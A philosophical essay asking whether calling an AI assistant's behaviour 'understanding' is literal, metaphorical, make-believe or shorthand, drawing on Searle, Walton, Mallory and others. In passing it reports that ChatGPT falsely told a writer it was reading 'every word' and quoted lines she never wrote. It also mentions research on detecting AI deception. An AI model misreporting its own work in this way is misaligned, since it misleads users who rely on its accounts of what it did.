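Searle's room contains rules that somebody wrote, as Schank's programs did. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that these rules can't just be a long list of questions and answers. A Chinese speaker outside can ask for the product of any two numbers, so a finite rulebook has to contain general methods that work for questions nobody listed. A list could be finite if it left out questions a person would refuse to attempt, such as multiplying numbers a million digits long, but it would still be absurdly large. Searle could accept all this, since he puts no limit on how sophisticated the program can be.

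A language model differs from Schank's programs in more important ways, and some philosophers have concluded that the Chinese Room doesn't apply to it. It works on long lists of numbers instead of single symbols for words. It learns from data, and developers also train many models on images. Brinz (2025), in *The Flashcard Sorter*, changes the story to include all of this. You volunteer for a study in which you sort cards with unfamiliar pictograms into boxes, following a book of rules called MODEL. After each day's sorting, you compare your box with one the researchers sent you, and a second book, TRAINING, tells you how to revise the rules in MODEL. In a later phase, you revise them according to a single extra card that arrives each morning. After months of this, the police come to your door because you have been explaining to terrorists how to build a bomb. The pictograms were ancient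 Egyptian numbers, and each box of about 12,000 cards stood for a word.

In Brinz's thought experiment, the police have evidence that you understood. The boxes for "trigger" and "detonator" contain similar numbers. You revised the box for "trigger" depending on whether the words before it concerned bombs or emotions, and some boxes in your training encoded pictures of bombs. The MODEL book is in your own handwriting. You are still innocent, because you had no idea what any of it was about. Brinz concludes that if Searle's argument works against older programs, it also works against language models, but he doesn't claim that the argument works.

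Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, thinks that trained networks weaken Searle's argument, because its appeal came from picturing a man who looks up shapes in a fixed book. In that book "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation to each other, and the man works in the same way whether the question is about feelings or geography. Networks, by contrast, learn representations in which related things lie close together. Kim gives the example of a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal map of a board it had never seen. Kim claims only that Searle's conclusion now needs other support, not that it is false.

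*Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in Robert Wright's newsletter Nonzero, goes further and challenges Searle's claim that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", that is, they handle the shapes of symbols without any meaning. The essay's example is an imaginary chart that scores animals for deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model places words on something like this chart, but with thousands of dimensions, which the essay treats as a way of connecting words with meanings.

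But Brinz's police make much the same argument, and it doesn't show that the card sorter understands. It may make Jekyll more believable, though. In 1980 a defender of the systems reply could say little about what in the process deserved to be called understanding. A defender can now point to the structure in the MODEL book, which nobody designed and which the sorter knows nothing about. Searle would answer that the numbers are only more symbols, and that a camera would only add others. The dispute then becomes whether words need *grounding* in the world and what could provide it.

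### Testing for metaphor

Even if Searle is right that no program understands anything, the user who said "It understood me" may have been speaking literally. People who said that the sun went round the Earth were wrong, but they meant it literally. Someone who uses a word metaphorically relies on its established meaning to suggest a likeness, without claiming that the word really applies. There are some rough ways to find out whether the user meant "understood" that way.

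To test whether a user means "understands" metaphorically, we can ask whether they would add "but not literally". "My lawn is thirsty, but not literally" is pedantic but acceptable. "My secretary understood the request, but not literally" is baffling. Many users would probably accept "It didn't literally understand me, but it did just what I wanted." They don't stand by the literal claim, but they may have meant the word as shorthand or make-believe rather than metaphor. Some may even have meant it literally and then backed down when they remembered an objection such as the Chinese Room. A user who sincerely refuses to add the words was not using a metaphor, whether or not the machine understands.

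We can also try to replace the word with a plain paraphrase, which helps show how much the user was claiming but not whether the word is a metaphor. "My lawn is thirsty" becomes "My lawn needs water", and little is lost. "It understood me" might become "It moved the right meeting and gave Dana the real reason." But the user may also have meant that the assistant would have coped if there had been two Danas, and, as we saw with Ryle, the list of such possibilities has no end even for a human secretary. So the lack of a complete paraphrase can't show that the word is literal for the secretary and metaphorical for the assistant. Nor does a good paraphrase show that a word is metaphorical, since "unmarried man" is a good paraphrase of "bachelor".

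Comparisons are better evidence of whether a speaker means the word literally. A user can seriously complain that "the assistant understood my request better than my secretary did", whereas "my lawn is thirstier than I am" is a joke, because a lawn's need for water and a person's desire to drink aren't on one scale. This suggests that the user isn't speaking figuratively about the assistant. But the comparison may only be about how well each of them did the job. Searle could also make sense of the comparison and call it false, because on his view the assistant understands nothing and even a bad secretary understands something. And some figurative comparisons sound natural too, such as calling a printer more stubborn than a mule.

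Finally, we can use the verb once for both the person and the machine. "The lawn and I are both thirsty" sounds like a joke because "thirsty" has to have two senses at once. "My secretary and the assistant both understood that Dana needed a reason" sounds fine, at least to anyone who hasn't already taken Searle's side. That is some evidence that "understood" has a single sense, but the sense might be a modest one, and the sentence might still be false of the assistant. We also can't rely on this evidence if the speaker is pretending, because a child can say that she and her doll are both hungry without changing the meaning of "hungry".

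None of these methods would settle the question alone. When someone says that a person understood and a machine did too, the comparison and the shared verb make "understood" look rather unlike "thirsty" said of a lawn. The philosopher Carrie Figdor rejects the metaphorical reading even when scientists apply psychological words to neurons and plants. But many people who say that a machine understood would happily add "not literally". One explanation is that the word's meaning is changing.

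### How metaphors die

A metaphor can become so familiar that it stops being one. When engineers first spoke of a computer's "memory", their hearers presumably had to think of human memory to understand the term. Now a child can learn the word from a computer's packaging, and "This laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory" is literally true or false. But the word has a new sense here, which is why "My laptop has more memory than my grandmother" is still a joke.

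"Fly" seems to have developed differently. We can say that the geese and the plane both flew south without it sounding like a pun, because a single sense now covers birds and aircraft. If "understand" is settling into a literal use for machines, it could acquire a separate sense, as "memory" did, or widen, as "fly" did. The comparison with the secretary suggests that it is widening.

People can also deliberately give a word a new sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank explained in 1978 that when he said his program SAM understood a story, he meant it could build a linked chain of causes representing what took place. In that sense SAM may well have understood stories. But by 2015 Schank was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something", so his definition had evidently not replaced the everyday sense even in his own usage.

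Some people think the dispute is only about words. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1984 that whether machines can think is about as relevant a question as whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't say that submarines swim, but someone who knows how deep and fast a submarine goes has no further fact to learn about whether it swims. The linguist Noam Chomsky compared asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese with asking whether aeroplanes fly. He pointed out that an Olympic long jumper covers about a tenth of the distance that a champion chicken flies, yet we don't say that people fly. He thought that no fact would settle such questions, and that we have to decide whether to extend the word metaphorically.

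Dijkstra was talking about "think", and his remark applies to "understand" only if we already know everything that matters about the machine, as we do with submarines. People who agree about the calendar may still not know how the assistant would handle a second Dana or whether it has any experience, and treating these questions as decisions about words would not help answer them.

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. But he predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". His date was too early, because people who say today that a machine thinks or understands should still expect to be contradicted, even though the claim no longer surprises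 anyone.

### Would a change in usage settle anything?

Turing mentions words and opinion together, but they can change for different reasons. A change in usage reflects a discovery if people start to say that machines "understand" because they have learned something about machines, but not if they are repeating the language of product advertisements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that Searle is "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*", which people are reluctant to use outside stereotypical conditions. That seems unfair, because there is an obvious difference between Searle reading English stories in the room and Searle shuffling Chinese symbols. Even if everyone agreed to say that he "understands" the Chinese as well, he still couldn't tell you what the man in the story did with the hamburger. People would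 need another word for the difference, and could then ask whether the assistant is more like Searle with the English or Searle with the Chinese.

Searle also observes that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and calling the simulation "wet" wouldn't change that. But a computer that simulates someone doing long division does get the answer, and a simulated game of chess is hard to distinguish from a real one. Much of the disagreement between Searle and his critics is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like long division, and we can't settle that by counting how many people say that machines "understand".

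Sometimes there is a good reason to change what a word covers. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they're talking about on A.I. consciousness* gives the example of ducks, which biologists now classify as dinosaurs. Biologists define dinosaurs by descent from a common ancestor, which ducks share, so the classification makes sense even if it sounds ridiculous at first. Adopting this definition changed nothing about ducks, but it groups animals in a way that helps to explain them. The philosopher Ned Block suggested in 1980 that we might have to revise our concept of understanding for a similar reason, if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings.

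The Nonzero essay proposes that a system understands if it processes information using structures that serve the same function as those critical to understanding in the human brain. This definition deliberately leaves out experience, so Searle's supporters would say that it changes the subject. But it would make whether a model understands a matter for research, not just a choice of words. Researchers would have to find out which brain structures are critical, and then look for their counterparts in the model.

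## Is it make-believe?

A child who says "The floor is lava" is playing. She knows the floor isn't lava, but she uses the word in its ordinary sense, because the game would be no fun otherwise. A user who says "It understood me" may be doing something similar, treating the assistant as a helper with a mind for as long as that is useful. "Understood" would then mean what it means when we say it of a human secretary, but the user wouldn't be claiming that the assistant really understands.

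### Props and games

Philosophers who take this view usually draw on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. As Mallory explains it, a proposition is *fictional* if the players of some game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it as part of the game. Being fictional in this sense does not make a proposition true.

A *prop* is a real thing whose features help determine what the players are to imagine. If the children have agreed that tree stumps are bears, and there is an unnoticed stump behind the bush, then in the game there is a bear behind the bush and the children are wrong to feel safe. A prop need not have been made for this purpose. An actor playing Brutus can use a banana as the dagger when he stabs Caesar. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell "Once upon a time there were three bears", and thinks we could enjoy the story although nobody wrote it.

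Usually people care about the story and use the props to tell it, which Walton calls *content-oriented* make-believe. But people can also use a story to learn about the props, which he calls *prop-oriented* make-believe. For example, if you ask where Crotone is and someone answers that it is on the arch of the Italian boot, you both imagine Italy as a boot only to locate the town. Caldarola and Plebani (2016) describe how this conveys information. If the rule of the game is that *q* is fictional exactly when *p* is really the case, then someone who says *q* within the game can tell a hearer that *p*.

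The philosopher Kendall Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, gives the example "Your computer has a virus". The speaker claims that the computer has features that would make it fictional, in a game of make-believe, that it has an infection. That claim can be false. Hearers need to recognise the game to understand the claim, but they don't have to imagine a sick computer, and the speaker isn't inviting them to. The example is a little dated, since "virus" now seems to have a literal sense for computers, as "memory" does. Walton also applies this account to many metaphors, so on his view the metaphorical and make-believe readings of "It understood me" overlap.

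### From what a chatbot "says" to what it understood

Mallory applies the theory to the text chatbots produce. He starts from the claim that this text literally means nothing, and he finds three kinds of argument for it in the philosophy of language.

- **Causal links.** A word refers to something because a chain of earlier uses leads back to that thing. On one version of this view, each new speaker has to intend to repeat the word as others used it, and a chatbot has no such intention.
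- **Intentions.** To mean something is to try to make one's thoughts or commitments known to someone else. Chatbots have no thoughts to make known.
- **Conventions.** Words have meaning because speakers follow conventions, and only someone who could do otherwise follows a convention. Driving on the left is a convention, whereas the beating of your heart isn't. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly held that only someone who could choose to speak insincerely can assert anything.

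Mallory applies these arguments only to the chatbots of his time and allows that they might not apply to later systems. But people treat the output as meaningful and learn things from it. Mallory thinks these people are either deluded, possibly on an unprecedented scale, or engaged in make-believe, and he finds make-believe more plausible.

His main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Playing a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, it repeated what patients typed and asked questions such as "How does that make you feel?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

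Mallory thinks this is unfair to her. If she had really believed that DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she would presumably also have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she didn't want a colleague there while she typed about private matters. He admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he was not there.

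The secretary's wish for privacy fits make-believe but is weak evidence for it, because people who write diaries also want privacy, and they neither believe nor pretend that the diary is listening. Mallory's point about her other beliefs is better, but it only counts against the idea that she took DOCTOR for a person. A user today may believe that an assistant understood a request in some modest sense that gives no reason to worry about switching it off. That belief could be true or false, but it is neither a pretence nor a delusion about a new form of life.

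Mallory also has to explain how people can learn anything from meaningless text. He compares chatbots to pocket calculators, which he thinks also produce only meaningless marks. We pretend that we ask the calculator for a sum and it answers, and we learn the sum because the marks reliably match what we would get if we worked it out correctly. People can play the same game with a Ouija board, but nothing makes its letters match the facts. If someone reports that "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm", hearers can ignore the false assumption that Siri says things and keep the part that answers their question.

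Mallory is writing about what chatbots "say", but his account extends naturally to "It understood me". He already treats a chatbot's grasp of language as belonging to a fictional character, like the intelligence of Sherlock Holmes, which depended on what Conan Doyle knew. In our example, the character is a helper, and the system is the prop. The user is to imagine that the helper understood if the system moves the right meeting and gives Dana the real reason, and that the helper didn't if the system never looked up which Dana was attending. These rules presumably come from how we judge secretaries. Someone who says "It understood me" is then telling hearers that the system has the features that make it true in the fiction that the helper understood. The report about Siri is useful for learning about a film, whereas this remark, like the one about Crotone, is useful for learning about the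 prop itself.

Mallory's three grounds apply less well to understanding. The one about intentions concerns speakers, and a person can understand a request without trying to communicate anything. The one about conventions is no more relevant, since a dog can apparently understand "sit" although it could never choose to speak insincerely. Causal links do seem relevant, because it is hard to see how anyone could understand a request about Dana without some connection to her. But an assistant that reads Dana's calendar entries may have such a connection.

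Mallory says that none of the three grounds rules out a neural network's having representations with content, just as a parrot's brain may have them although its speech means nothing. So even if the assistant's note to Dana were meaningless, the system might still have understood the request. Anyone who extends Mallory's view to "understood" needs a separate reason to doubt the literal claim, such as Searle's argument or Strawson's.

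### Does the output mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend Mallory's premise with the example of Sita, who mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. More generally, they think that only a speaker's attitudes can settle what marks mean on a given occasion, because the same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. These attitudes needn't be explicit, and Sita doesn't have to think about conventions when she speaks.

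They argue that language models lack even implicit attitudes of this kind. Each token has a number, and "bat" has the same number whether it means the animal or the piece of equipment. The same type of network could process proteins, and it has no indication that its numbers stand for words.

The point about "bat" is weak, because the network revises its vectors to fit the surrounding text. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe how training separates the vectors for "racket" according to whether the nearby words concern tennis or noise. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce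 the same output. This suggests that the weights alone don't determine what the output means. But the history of the words might determine it, and the two models would have learned from communities with different histories.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the output seems meaningful. They say that a reader in effect pretends a competent speaker produced it, and so gives it an *ersatz* meaning. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and the output is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." You take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and gives you the best chance of learning something. This is close to Mallory's view, although they reach it mainly through cases of ambiguity.

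Stone and Stojnić agree that there are good reasons to think chatbots have no communicative intentions, but they deny that meaningful output requires them. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is still meaningful, and because it is false, it would lose them the point in a quiz. Or suppose a doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm" when he meant to text his child. If the nurse then carries out a test, the nurse has followed a real instruction.

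On their account, a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that produced it selected an item with the right history in a community of speakers. People and chatbots select words in this way, but a wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand does not. The account also explains Sita's mistake, since she selected the word for the animal. They compare chatbots to a chess computer, whose output counts as moves in chess although the computer doesn't intend to follow the rules.

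The slip and the misdirected text both come from people who intended to say something, so they show that meaning can depart from intention, but not that meaning can exist without any intention. The chess computer is the better argument for the second claim, at least for anyone willing to say that a computer has beaten them at chess.

Stone and Stojnić also point out that we need meaning to criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. The output included the claim that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. The natural complaint is that the output was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that it was false only given the meaning Guinzburg supplied, but that seems a roundabout way to describe a serious complaint.

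If Stone and Stojnić are right, the assistant's note to Dana really means that the meeting has moved, but it doesn't follow that the assistant understood the note or the request that led to it. They deliberately set the bar for meaning so low that a mindless program could meet it by finding passages of text and stitching them together. They also leave open whether a chatbot means anything by its output. So they remove a reason to think that users are pretending when they read the note, but they don't show that "It understood me" is literally true.

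### Does the character have a mind?

On Mallory's account, the user is the one pretending. *Role play with large language models*, a 2023 paper by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, instead describes the system as playing a role. On this view, everyday mental words describe the character, not the underlying network. "It understood me" would then be rather like "Hamlet understood the ghost", which a critic can say without pretending. But "playing a role" can't mean quite the same thing here as it does for an actor, who has to understand the part.

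In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the character plausibly has a mind of its own. They first consider a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her desire to keep order at court, which he could never do from the activity of Roberta's neurons. But we don't need to suppose that there are four minds in the room, because Roberta's own beliefs and her wish to keep the game going explain what the Queen does just as well. They also explain what happens when Roberta drops out of character.

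Their other comparison is with Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends on a desert island in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him there, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, because Wilson never does anything that could correct them. A chatbot's character responds to its users, so two users who both predict that it will refuse a request can find out they were wrong.

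Keeling and Street also argue that the character has no equivalent of Roberta behind it. They point out that several models may contribute to one conversation, and they cite evidence that outside such conversations a model's output doesn't look like the work of a coherent mind. They conclude that the best explanation of many conversations involves two minds, the user's and the character's. They don't claim that the character is conscious.

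Keeling and Street's argument concerns beliefs, desires and intentions. It seems to extend to understanding, since supposing that the character understood the request helps a user predict that it will ask which Dana to write to. "It understood me" could then be literally true of the character. But Keeling and Street assume *interpretationism*, the view that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that are well explained by attributing them, and they don't try to prove it.

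It may also be possible to explain what the character says without a mind either behind the character or in it. Keeling and Street accept such an explanation when a user types "You are a pirate" and gets the usual pirate talk, because the reply is explained by the model predicting text to fit the instruction. An opponent could likewise say that the calendar assistant just continues the text as a helpful assistant would. But to predict anything from that, the user has to work out what a helpful assistant would understand and want to do. Keeling and Street can take this as a sign that the character has a mind, while Mallory can say that people use a fiction in exactly this way. An interpretationist thinks that having a mind requires nothing more than being successfully predicted in this way, but someone who doesn't hold that view could accept all the predictions and still side with Mallory.

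### "But I wasn't pretending"

Many people who say "It understood me" would be surprised to hear that they were pretending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) distinguishes *hermeneutic* fictionalism, the view that people already speak in a fictional spirit, from *revolutionary* fictionalism, the view that they ought to. Jason Stanley argues against the hermeneutic view in *Hermeneutic Fictionalism*. One of his examples is arithmetic, which some philosophers treat as a pretence that there are numbers. People who do arithmetic would deny that they are pretending, so these philosophers must hold that people can pretend without being able to tell. Stanley thinks this is a drastic conclusion, because pretending is an attitude like believing, and we can normally tell whether we believe something or are only pretending.

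He also cites research showing that many autistic children seldom play pretend games and have difficulty with figurative language but are good at arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic doesn't depend on the capacity for pretence. His point about what people can tell applies unchanged to "It understood me". The point about autism would need new evidence, for example on whether people who find pretend play difficult also have trouble talking about what a chatbot understood.

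Another of Stanley's objections has less force here. Stanley argues that we can understand sentences we have never heard before because we know how their parts combine, whereas the rules of make-believe are often unsystematic. But Stanley accepts that some games, such as cowboys and Indians, are based on simple analogies. Talk about the assistant seems to work the same way. A hearer who knows what "She understood the request but not the reason for it" means can easily work out what it would mean in a game where the assistant is a secretary.

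People also rely on the claim. A child doesn't eat a mud pie, but a user who thinks the assistant understood may stop checking the calendar. The fictionalist has a good reply. Someone who sets off for Crotone after hearing that it is on the arch of the Italian boot also relies on make-believe, because they use what they learned from it about Italy. In the same way, the user relies on how the system handles meetings. The reply works less well for someone who confides in a chatbot after a bereavement and feels understood. Make-believe could explain their tears, as it does at the theatre. But theatregoers already know that the characters aren't real, while this person might be hurt to learn that nobody had understood.

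If critics object that users don't notice any pretence, the fictionalist can reply that users needn't be actively pretending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walton thinks it is enough that they take part in a way of talking that involves a pretence. The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Mark Crimmins: "we are instituting a manner of speaking, not painting a fantasy world". That seems right about the Italian boot, since few people who mention it picture a real boot. But if the pretence requires no active pretending, it is hard to distinguish from a new or wider sense of "understands".

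Asking whether the speaker would add "but not literally" helps here too. Anyone who mentions the Italian boot would add it, but a user who refuses to add it to "It understood me" was probably not pretending. We would need surveys to find out how many users would refuse. Mallory accepts that some users really do believe what they say, and mentions the controversy over LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers claimed was sentient.

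The fictionalist can also adopt the revolutionary version, which recommends that people treat "It understood me" as make-believe from now on. Stanley's objection doesn't apply to this version, because a recommendation makes no claim about what people have been doing so far. A user who only wants to talk about meetings could easily follow the advice. But a user who thinks the assistant literally understood, in some modest sense, will want to know why she should start pretending something she believes. The fictionalist would first have to give her a reason to doubt it, and Walton's theory doesn't supply one.

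## Is the word shorthand for what the system does, or is it meant literally?

A user may find metaphor and make-believe too elaborate as explanations. On the shorthand reading, she used "understood" as a label because the full story about the calendar and the note would have taken too long to tell.

Engineers and scientists seem to use psychological words as shorthand constantly. "The scheduler wants a date" is much quicker than describing the code. Neuroscientists say that a neuron "prefers" movement in a certain direction. In the comments on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (2015), one reader suggests that neuroscientists are only describing how the neuron's firing rate varies with direction, and that they would drop the word and show a graph if anyone took it psychologically. Another reader adds that we could say a weighted die has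 a preference for rolling a six.

The shorthand reading explains why people who don't believe in machine minds are still comfortable using mental words for language models. It also seems easy to check, since anyone who uses a word as shorthand should be able to say what it stands for.

### A procedure named UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues were fooling themselves with "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as names for what you would like a program to do instead of what it does. His examples include "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and is more likely to mislead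 himself than anyone else. McDermott says the researcher should call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it does part of the job of understanding.

The essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott advises the programmer to put meaningless names in key places "and see if he still admires his system". If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which looks much less like knowledge.

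McDermott's warning doesn't rule out shorthand. A label is harmless if the person using it can say what it stands for. It misleads people when they infer from the word's everyday meaning that the program does something it doesn't.

A language model does fairly well on this test. Nobody labelled any of its weights UNDERSTAND, and training would have gone the same way if the developers had called the whole network G0034. The user could replace "understood" with "G0034" and still be impressed that the assistant moved the right meeting and gave Dana the real reason. But if the assistant writes "I understand, you'd like to see Dana later", the words "I understand" are as suggestive as McDermott's label, and the user shouldn't count them as evidence of anything.

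### Writing it out in full

Suppose the user tries to say what "It understood me" is short for. She might start with "It moved the meeting with Dana to 1:30 and sent her a message with the reason." But she also means that the assistant would have handled a second Dana or a late lunch. The list of such cases is endless, as with Ryle's lists for people.

She could end the list with "and so on", but anyone continuing it needs to know what belongs on it. Noticing that Dana is on holiday perhaps belongs, while translating the request into Portuguese doesn't. The obvious rule is to include whatever an assistant that understood the request would do, but that rule uses the very word the list was meant to replace.

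"It would have responded appropriately in similar cases" looks more promising. "Appropriately" presumably means "as the user wanted", which is allowed because the speaker only has to remove mental words about the assistant, not the user. "Similar" is the difficult word. An assistant could understand this request and still fail at one about the same meeting that involves three time zones. The relevant cases seem to be those where understanding this request would be enough to get the answer right.

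She could instead choose a hundred test cases and a pass mark of 95. That standard is clear, and for many engineering purposes it would be better than "understood". But it replaces the word rather than explaining what it means, because people who say "It understood me" don't mean to imply that an assistant that scored 94 wouldn't have.

A user who has never heard of weights can't mean "understood" as shorthand for a description of the model's computation. That description would be finite and contain no mental words, but it would list the tokens, the weights and every step. It would also be too specific. If the user said that Claude and Gemini both understood a request, the word would mean something different for each, because the two descriptions would share very little.

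The philosopher David Lewis found a way to define many mental words at once, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to belief and desire in AI systems. We start with the platitudes of *folk psychology*, our everyday practice of explaining people by their mental states. One platitude might be that people who want something, and believe an action will get it, tend to perform that action. We then replace each mental word with a variable, which leaves only the claim that there are some states, *x*, *y* and so on, related to each other and to behaviour in these ways. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. Finally, we look for the states that make it true. To cover "understand", we could add the platitude that someone who understands a request and wants to comply usually does what the speaker asked.

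If this worked, it would leave no mental words, but it would work for the human secretary too. It would define understanding, in people and machines alike, as whatever state plays a certain role, and the user's remark would be literally true if the assistant had such a state. This is an undemanding literal reading. People can also disagree about what the role is. According to *AI Wellbeing*, an account based on dispositions allows that some AI systems have beliefs and desires, but one that takes the roles from a scientific theory of human cognition may not, because the systems are built so differently from humans.

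Researchers who study deception have a practical reason to keep using mental words. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers avoiding them, but warns that this would make strategic deception hard to discuss, because calling a system deceptive already describes it as an agent with beliefs and aims.

None of this refutes the shorthand reading. "The economy is slowing" summarises more purchases and decisions than anyone could list, and we don't conclude that the economy is something more than those purchases and decisions. "Understood" could summarise the assistant's behaviour and computation in the same loose way. But the user can't list everything that "understood" implies about her secretary either. If she says the word is shorthand only when she applies it to the assistant, she needs some other way to explain the difference.

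### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street ask whether researchers speak literally when they attribute *credences*, or degrees of confidence in a proposition, to language models. They describe three ways researchers measure credences. Suppose we want to know how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. We can ask it how confident it is and accept the answer, say 75%. We can ask it a hundred times who directed the film and, if it answers "David Fincher" 95 times, put its confidence at about 95%. Or we can give it the statement, ask whether it is true or false, and look up the probability that the network assigns to "True" as the next token.

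Keeling and Street argue that because "The model is 75% confident" looks like a description of a fact about the model, we should take it as one unless we have a reason not to. They think the measurements strengthen this presumption, because people who collect evidence for a number seem to believe that it measures something real. But what it measures needn't be mental. A mechanic who says that an engine is happiest at 3,000 revolutions a minute may have excellent measurements of how it runs without believing that it has feelings.

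They then try to rule out two kinds of shorthand. The first treats "75% confident" as just a report of a token's probability. The simplest version of this reading fails because researchers attribute confidence about who directed films, as well as about which token comes next. A defender could still try a more complicated formula, such as the total probability of all the answers that mean "Fincher".

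Or perhaps the number is just something researchers can get out of the model, whether or not it reflects any confidence inside. Engineers who want to limit misinformation might want calibrated estimates, so that 80% of the claims marked "80%" turn out to be true. For that purpose, it doesn't matter where the estimates come from. Keeling and Street reply that the researchers typically say they also want models to be honest about their own internal states, and that some warn that a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model's confidence is distinct from the numbers it produces.

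This is the best part of the argument, and it shows that these researchers are talking about something inside the model. It is less clear that they mean a mental state like the ones people have. Keeling and Street consider whether the researchers might mean a merely similar state, a "schmedence", and reject this partly because one group compares models to students in an exam, who can give the same answer with different degrees of "uncertainty or comprehension". One group's comparison is rather thin evidence about a whole field. A researcher can want a model's reports to match its internal states and still think of those states as variables in a computation.

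### From "confident" to "understood"

The presumption of a literal reading also applies to "understand", since "It understood the request" looks as much like a description as "It is 75% confident" does. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the same presumption to mental words in general, reading them literally unless someone offers a more plausible account of what they mean. They add that they know of no systematic study of how scientists use these words about language models.

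The point about measurement is weaker for "understood". One well-known benchmark, General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), has nine tasks, including sentence classification and sentiment analysis (working out the attitude a text expresses). "Understanding" here is part of the name of an engineering field, though McDermott would probably have suggested another name. A team that reports a GLUE score may not believe in anything beyond the score, but the user in our example hasn't measured anything.

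If "It understood me" is shorthand, the most plausible translation is "It handled my request properly". Nobody would take it to report the probability of a token. Keeling and Street don't discuss the "handled properly" reading, because it isn't a plausible translation of "It is confident".

To rule out the shorthand reading, we would need something like Grzankowski and colleagues' point about imitation, and people do distinguish between getting things right and understanding them. They describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised answers the tutor had used before. Although the student did well on the first tests, we would hesitate to say that he understood arithmetic.

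A related ambiguity arises when researchers ask whether models have "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), they may be asking whether a model reaches the same conclusions as people, or whether it does so by the same kinds of computation. Cognitive scientists sometimes use the term as shorthand for the fact that people attribute mental states, and sometimes for a specific claim about how they do it.

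Anyone who makes these distinctions isn't using "understand" as shorthand for correct answers. But it could still be shorthand for an ability that holds up under new tests, or for a kind of computation, and neither description needs a mental word. Keeling and Street's point therefore supports a literal reading of "understood" less strongly than a literal reading of "confident". We can easily imagine a model whose output gives 80% confidence while something inside it corresponds to 40%. It is harder to say what is missing from an assistant that only imitates understanding if it passes every test that rewords the question or adds a second Dana. Searle would say that the understanding is missing, and a user who agrees with him that there is a further fact here isn't using the word as shorthand.

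Suppose the user learns that the assistant copied both the new time and the reason from an old template that happened to fit. If she says "Then it didn't understand me after all", she meant more by "understood" than that the assistant had changed the calendar. Perhaps that was all she meant if she doesn't mind, since the meeting is in the right place.

### Neurons that prefer and plants that decide

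Biologists were using mental words for unlikely subjects long before chatbots existed. In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a brain cell as "preferring" a slit of a particular width and orientation. Others have written that plants and fruit flies decide. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, argues that we should take these reports literally by default, and that the verbs refer to the same capacities in neurons and plants as in people. She later named this view *literalism*.

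Part of Figdor's argument is about verbs. "Pirouette" is a word for what ballet dancers do, so saying that the earth pirouettes around the sun is a metaphor, whereas "rotate" is literally true of both dancers and planets. If only people could literally prefer things, "prefer" should behave like "pirouette", and we would expect people to use it rarely for nonhuman subjects and to hear it as figurative when they did. Figdor argues from linguistic evidence that common psychological verbs behave like "rotate" instead. She thinks verbs for activities can generally keep their meaning across very different subjects much more easily than nouns for objects can.

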